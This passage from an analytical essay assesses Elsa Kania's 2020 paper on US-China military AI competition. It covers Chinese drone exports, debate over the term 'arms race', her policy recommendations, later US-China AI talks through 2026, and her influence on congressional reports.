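Two years later, Donald Trump and Xi appeared to go further. After they met in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work. "Involved" is also a weak word, because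 an officer who launches the radar-hunting munition is involved in the decision to attack even if nobody knows which radar it will hit.

### Drone exports and the Ziyan claim

Kania saw another conflict between China's diplomacy and its arms sales. In November 2019, a month after China's statement to the General Assembly committee, US Defense Secretary Mark Esper warned that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones to the Middle East that were "advertised as capable of full autonomy, including the ability to conduct targeted strikes." The news site *Defense One* reported in its headline that China was exporting "killer robots" to the region, omitting Esper's qualification that the drones were advertised as autonomous.

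Esper did not name a weapon. Kania thought he might have meant one made by Ziyan, a Chinese company that had shown its Blowfish A3 helicopter drone at a Russian air show that summer. She acknowledges in note 75 that, beyond the company's "marketing and self-description," nobody could confirm what the drone could do. Arms makers have a reason to exaggerate, and "full autonomy" in a brochure might mean only that the drone can follow a route and land by itself. Esper's charge is therefore good evidence that a Chinese company wanted to sell autonomous weapons, but not that any customer received one.

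Even if the advertising was accurate, the sale would not have violated the ban China proposed, because a drone that its owner can recall lacks at least one of the five traits.

The evidence for China's exports of ordinary armed drones is much better. Kania names two models, the Wing Loong and the CH-4, and reports that the CH-4's maker had opened factories in Pakistan, Myanmar and Saudi Arabia. Chinese drones were cheaper than American ones, and Chinese companies could sell to militaries that American companies were unable or unwilling to supply. Some of the drones crashed, but exports could provide data for improving them, which is useful to a country whose forces have not fought a recent war.

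She then makes a more sweeping claim, that "over 90% of armed drone sales have been by Chinese companies" to date. The endnote doesn't support this, because the two works it cites "for context," a think-tank primer from 2015 and a journal article from 2016, are too old to cover sales up to 2020. She also doesn't say whether the percentage refers to the number of drones, the number of contracts or their value.

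Later figures from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which tracks arms transfers, allow a rough check of Kania's figure. Al Jazeera reported in January 2023 that, by SIPRI's count, China had delivered about 282 combat drones to 17 countries over the previous decade, while the United States had delivered 12. For China's share to exceed 90 percent, all exporters other than China and the United States could together have delivered no more than 19. Turkey alone had almost certainly passed that number by then, having sold its Bayraktar TB2 to Ukraine, Azerbaijan and many other countries. Most of those sales came late in the decade, so Kania's figure may have been close to the truth when she wrote, but it is not a reliable description of the market now.

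Kania expected that, if the trend in drone exports continued, China would also spread AI-enabled and autonomous weapons. A large share of drone exports would not by itself make China a large exporter of AI weapons, because that depends on what software the drones carry. The Wing Loong and CH-4 sales show only that Chinese companies have customers for their drones. Commercial drones pose a different danger. In Kania's example, the Islamic State group used drones made by the Chinese company DJI for surveillance and as improvised bombs. DJI sells to hobbyists and photographers, so controls on military exports would not necessarily have kept its drones out of the group's hands.

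## Did it change how Americans assess a military AI race?

Kania's paper argues that each side tends to expect the worst of the other. Chinese assessments exaggerate American intentions and capabilities. The PLA is so secretive that American planners know little about its strategy and may fall back on worst-case predictions. If both sides plan against an exaggerated enemy, both will build more weapons than they need, and each will take the other's new weapons as proof that it was right to worry.

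Kania's main example of an American announcement that may have spurred China on is the Third Offset Strategy, which the Pentagon launched in 2014. The timing fits, since China's state missile maker began working on deep learning for target recognition in 2015. But the PLA's interest in AI predates the strategy by decades, and the victory of Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo over the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 was another stimulus. The next month, the journal *China Military Science* published a summary, which Kania cites in an endnote, of a workshop on the match and its meaning for military command. The American announcement was probably one cause among several, and China might have done much the same without it.

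### Is "arms race" the right phrase?

Three months before the paper came out, Kania told Gady that she was "absolutely exhausted by talk of an 'AI arms race.'" She said that AI is not a weapons system and that American and Chinese researchers were still working together extensively. She also worried that the phrase distracted people from economic growth, which military strength depends on. She did not think anyone could name a single leading country. The United States might do better in cyber operations, China in hypersonic weapons that operate autonomously, and Russia in using unmanned systems in cities.

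The most prominent body to describe a race was the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress set up to advise it on military and other security uses of AI. NSCAI's *Final Report*, from March 2021, refers to "the race for AI supremacy." The commission agreed with Kania that AI is not a single invention like a stealth bomber, but it didn't think this ruled out a race. It called China an AI peer in many areas and took seriously China's ambition to lead the world in AI within a decade. The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* compares this language to Cold War warnings about bomber and missile "gaps."

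The case for calling this an "arms race" is stronger if it considers only weapons, not AI in general. Two countries are in an arms race if each builds up its weapons in response to the other, even if the weapons are of different kinds. Drone swarms and missiles that recognize their own targets are weapons, and Kania's account of the Third Offset describes this kind of response. According to The Verge's *China is worried an AI arms race could lead to accidental war*, a CNAS report found that Chinese officials also increasingly saw an AI "arms race" dynamic as a threat to peace.

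Kania's point that nobody can count AI the way they count ships can also support talk of a race. Before the First World War, the British could count the battleships in German shipyards. A government that can't inspect its rival's software has to guess, and a cautious planner will guess high. Kania herself told Gady that this ambiguity could lead countries to misjudge the military balance. She also said that the first military to use AI to its full potential could gain an edge, which gives countries a reason to race.

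American spending is weaker evidence than it looks. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2020), the Pentagon's unclassified investment in AI grew from just over $600 million in fiscal year 2016 to $2.5 billion in fiscal year 2021, including autonomy. But the service's *Emerging Military Technologies* (Sayler 2022) gives about $1.1 billion for fiscal year 2023, presumably because it leaves autonomy out. Spending therefore either quadrupled or less than doubled, depending on what one counts. Some of the spending also had little to do with China. Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known early AI program, analyzed drone video from Iraq and Syria to find insurgents.

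"Arms race" seems a fair description of some weapons the United States and China are building against each other, but not of AI as a whole, which is mostly civilian. The term can do harm if it leads officials to believe that being first matters more than testing.

### The ten recommendations

Kania ends with ten recommendations for the United States, which amount to advice to know more, compete carefully and talk.

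Kania wanted American intelligence agencies to make better use of public sources, and the government to fund large-scale translation of Chinese military and technical writing. She thought China collected and used foreign technical material on a far greater scale than the United States did. She also recommended more language training and better forecasting, perhaps by reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until 1995.

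Four of the report's recommendations concern how to compete. The Pentagon should keep investing, especially in basics such as compatible databases, modern computer systems and skilled staff. It should make its AI safe and secure, publicly commit to using it ethically, and consider how China will react before announcing a new program.

The other five recommendations involve talking with other countries. Kania wanted the United States to agree on norms with its allies and to work with other countries, including rivals, on standards for testing military AI. She recommended starting with unofficial meetings of experts (Track 2) and moving toward official ones (Track 1). She also wanted direct contact between the American and Chinese militaries. She thought the major arms exporters might cooperate to keep AI weapons away from terrorists, since none of them would benefit from losing control of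 the technology.

These recommendations are in tension with one another. Beijing may see an investment that the Pentagon considers necessary to keep its lead as a reason to redouble its own efforts, however reassuring American officers are in meetings. Kania also asks the United States to be careful about disclosing its capabilities but fairly open about its intentions. That is workable up to a point, because the Pentagon can publish its testing rules without revealing what a weapon can do, but Chinese officials can't check whether it follows them. She also wants American officials to keep pointing out inconsistencies between China's diplomacy and its weapons programs, which is reasonable but unlikely to make the talks friendlier. She doesn't say which goal should take priority when they conflict.

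### What became of them

Washington did several of the things Kania recommended, but it had started on some of them before she wrote. The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, two months before her paper. As Sayler recounts, it then issued guidance in May 2021 and an implementation plan in June 2022. Spending on AI was already rising. Research using Chinese public sources has grown considerably, as the later procurement studies show.

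Official talks with China took longer. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of its final report, NSCAI noted that the United States had a regular dialogue with Russia on strategic security but none with China, which had resisted the idea for nearly a decade. Over the previous year, however, Chinese experts had joined several Track 2 meetings on the safety of military AI. The commission saw this as a possible sign of interest in official talks and urged the government to pursue them. It suggested rules for encounters between autonomous systems, modeled on a 1972 US-Soviet agreement to prevent incidents at sea.

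The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who co-led the American delegation, had co-edited the Brookings series and commented on Kania's paper before publication, so he had read her advice. But so many people were recommending such talks by then that they can't be attributed to her paper. Kania herself had recommended talks in a December 2019 CSET brief with Andrew Imbrie. CNAS returned to the subject in July 2023 with a report by Stokes and colleagues on managing the risks of military AI.

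The two governments reached a firmer arrangement when Xi visited Washington in September 2026. They agreed to hold regular exchanges on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence," Donald Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese text has "AI." The next exchange was due by November, as Berkowitz (2026) also reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

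This is close to what Kania wanted, though economic officials have been unusually prominent in it. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported "candid, in-depth and constructive" exchanges on AI during trade consultations that month. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the vague understanding that humans should be involved in military decisions and counted it among the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia, according to a Reuters report in Air Force Times. Udinmwen points out that Washington was tightening its restrictions on Chinese companies at the same time. The September announcements don't define an AI "incident" or mention standards for testing weapons. It isn't clear whether an officer would use the AI channel or the military one if a software error caused a Chinese drone to fire on an American ship.

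### Whom Washington cited

The influence of Kania's 2017 report, *Battlefield Singularity*, is much easier to trace than that of her 2020 paper. When CNAS (2017) launched the report, Paul Scharre called it "a must-read for national security professionals." Scharre ran the CNAS program where Kania worked, so his praise was partly promotion. But the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute posted Kania's summary on its website, and Congress's researchers came to rely on the report.

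The China section of the Congressional Research Service's AI report, updated in November 2020, cites Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* in eight footnotes. It draws on *Battlefield Singularity* for an account of a swarm of 1,000 drones that a Chinese university flew at an air show, for China's fear of a widening "generational gap" with the American military, and for the argument that an army with centralized command and little trust in subordinates may resist autonomous systems. Members of Congress could therefore learn much of Kania's account of the rivalry without reading the Brookings paper.

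Just before the China section, the service warns that America's competitors "may have fewer moral, legal, or ethical qualms" about developing military AI, and cites the 2017 report as an example. Seven months earlier, Kania had written that there was "no clear evidence" that the PLA was more inclined than other militaries to remove humans from decisions. Both statements could be true, because a country could have few qualms about military AI and still want people in charge of it. But the congressional report would leave a reader more worried about China than Kania's latest work would.

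The most likely explanation is that updating a long document usually means adding to it, so old footnotes stay in. Daniel Hoadley, an Air Force fellow, wrote the original version of the congressional report, and Kelley Sayler later updated it. In November 2022, Sayler was still citing *Battlefield Singularity* for the statement that China "is developing a suite of AI tools for cyber operations," stating a five-year-old finding in the present tense.

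None of the 32 endnotes in the AI commission's chapter on autonomous weapons mentions Kania, although they cite both outside reviewers of her 2020 paper, Scharre and Larry Lewis. The commission makes some of the same points as she does, for instance that China has published nothing equivalent to the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons. Anyone who followed the subject could have noticed that, so the similarity is not evidence of influence. The commission did know Kania's work, since its chapter on AI and warfare cites her June 2019 testimony to Congress to explain what the PLA means by "intelligentized" operations.

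The commission was less guarded than Kania about China's conduct. It judged that America's competitors were unlikely to follow the same ethical and legal standards, but its example of reckless deployment was Russia's use of poorly performing ground robots in Syria. For China, it pointed to exports of "armed drones with autonomous functionalities" and named Ziyan's helicopter drone, citing the *Defense One* story about "killer robots." It attributed its claims about the drone's abilities to Ziyan's advertising but left out Kania's warning that nobody could confirm them.

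Sayler reports that Congress has passed a number of the commission's recommendations into law, but no similar evidence links the 2020 Brookings paper to a law, a program or a change in an official assessment. The paper may still have had influence that these few documents don't show, since officials read papers they never cite and Kania knew many of the people involved. On this evidence, though, her direct influence came mainly from her 2017 and 2019 work, and the 2020 paper's own effect was probably slight.

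### The race since 2025

American officials now use the word "race" freely. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which had heard testimony from Kania five years earlier, asked Congress for a program like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work). The Trump administration called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. Both the proposal and the plan cover far more than weapons, so they use "race" in the broad sense that Kania thought misleading.

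The CSET studies and the Pentagon's 2025 report on the PLA are generally more careful when they describe particular Chinese weapons. Kania's caution about evidence has therefore lasted better than her objection to the language of racing. But such caution is standard among people who study secretive militaries, so it may not have come from her.

Some of the debate has also moved away from autonomous weapons. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), starts from reports that American forces used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in the Iran war and in Operation Absolute Resolve, the January 2026 raid in Venezuela. They used it through the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the project that once searched drone video for insurgents. ARI argues that weapons able to kill without supervision are an old concern, and that the urgent problem is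 the spread of modern AI into many more parts of military operations.

If that is right, a count of autonomous weapons would leave out much of the competition, because a language model that helps a headquarters plan a strike is not a weapon under either the Chinese or the American definition. The PLA would also have something new to react to, since its planners have studied American programs closely for years and can now study American wars in which the AI was used.
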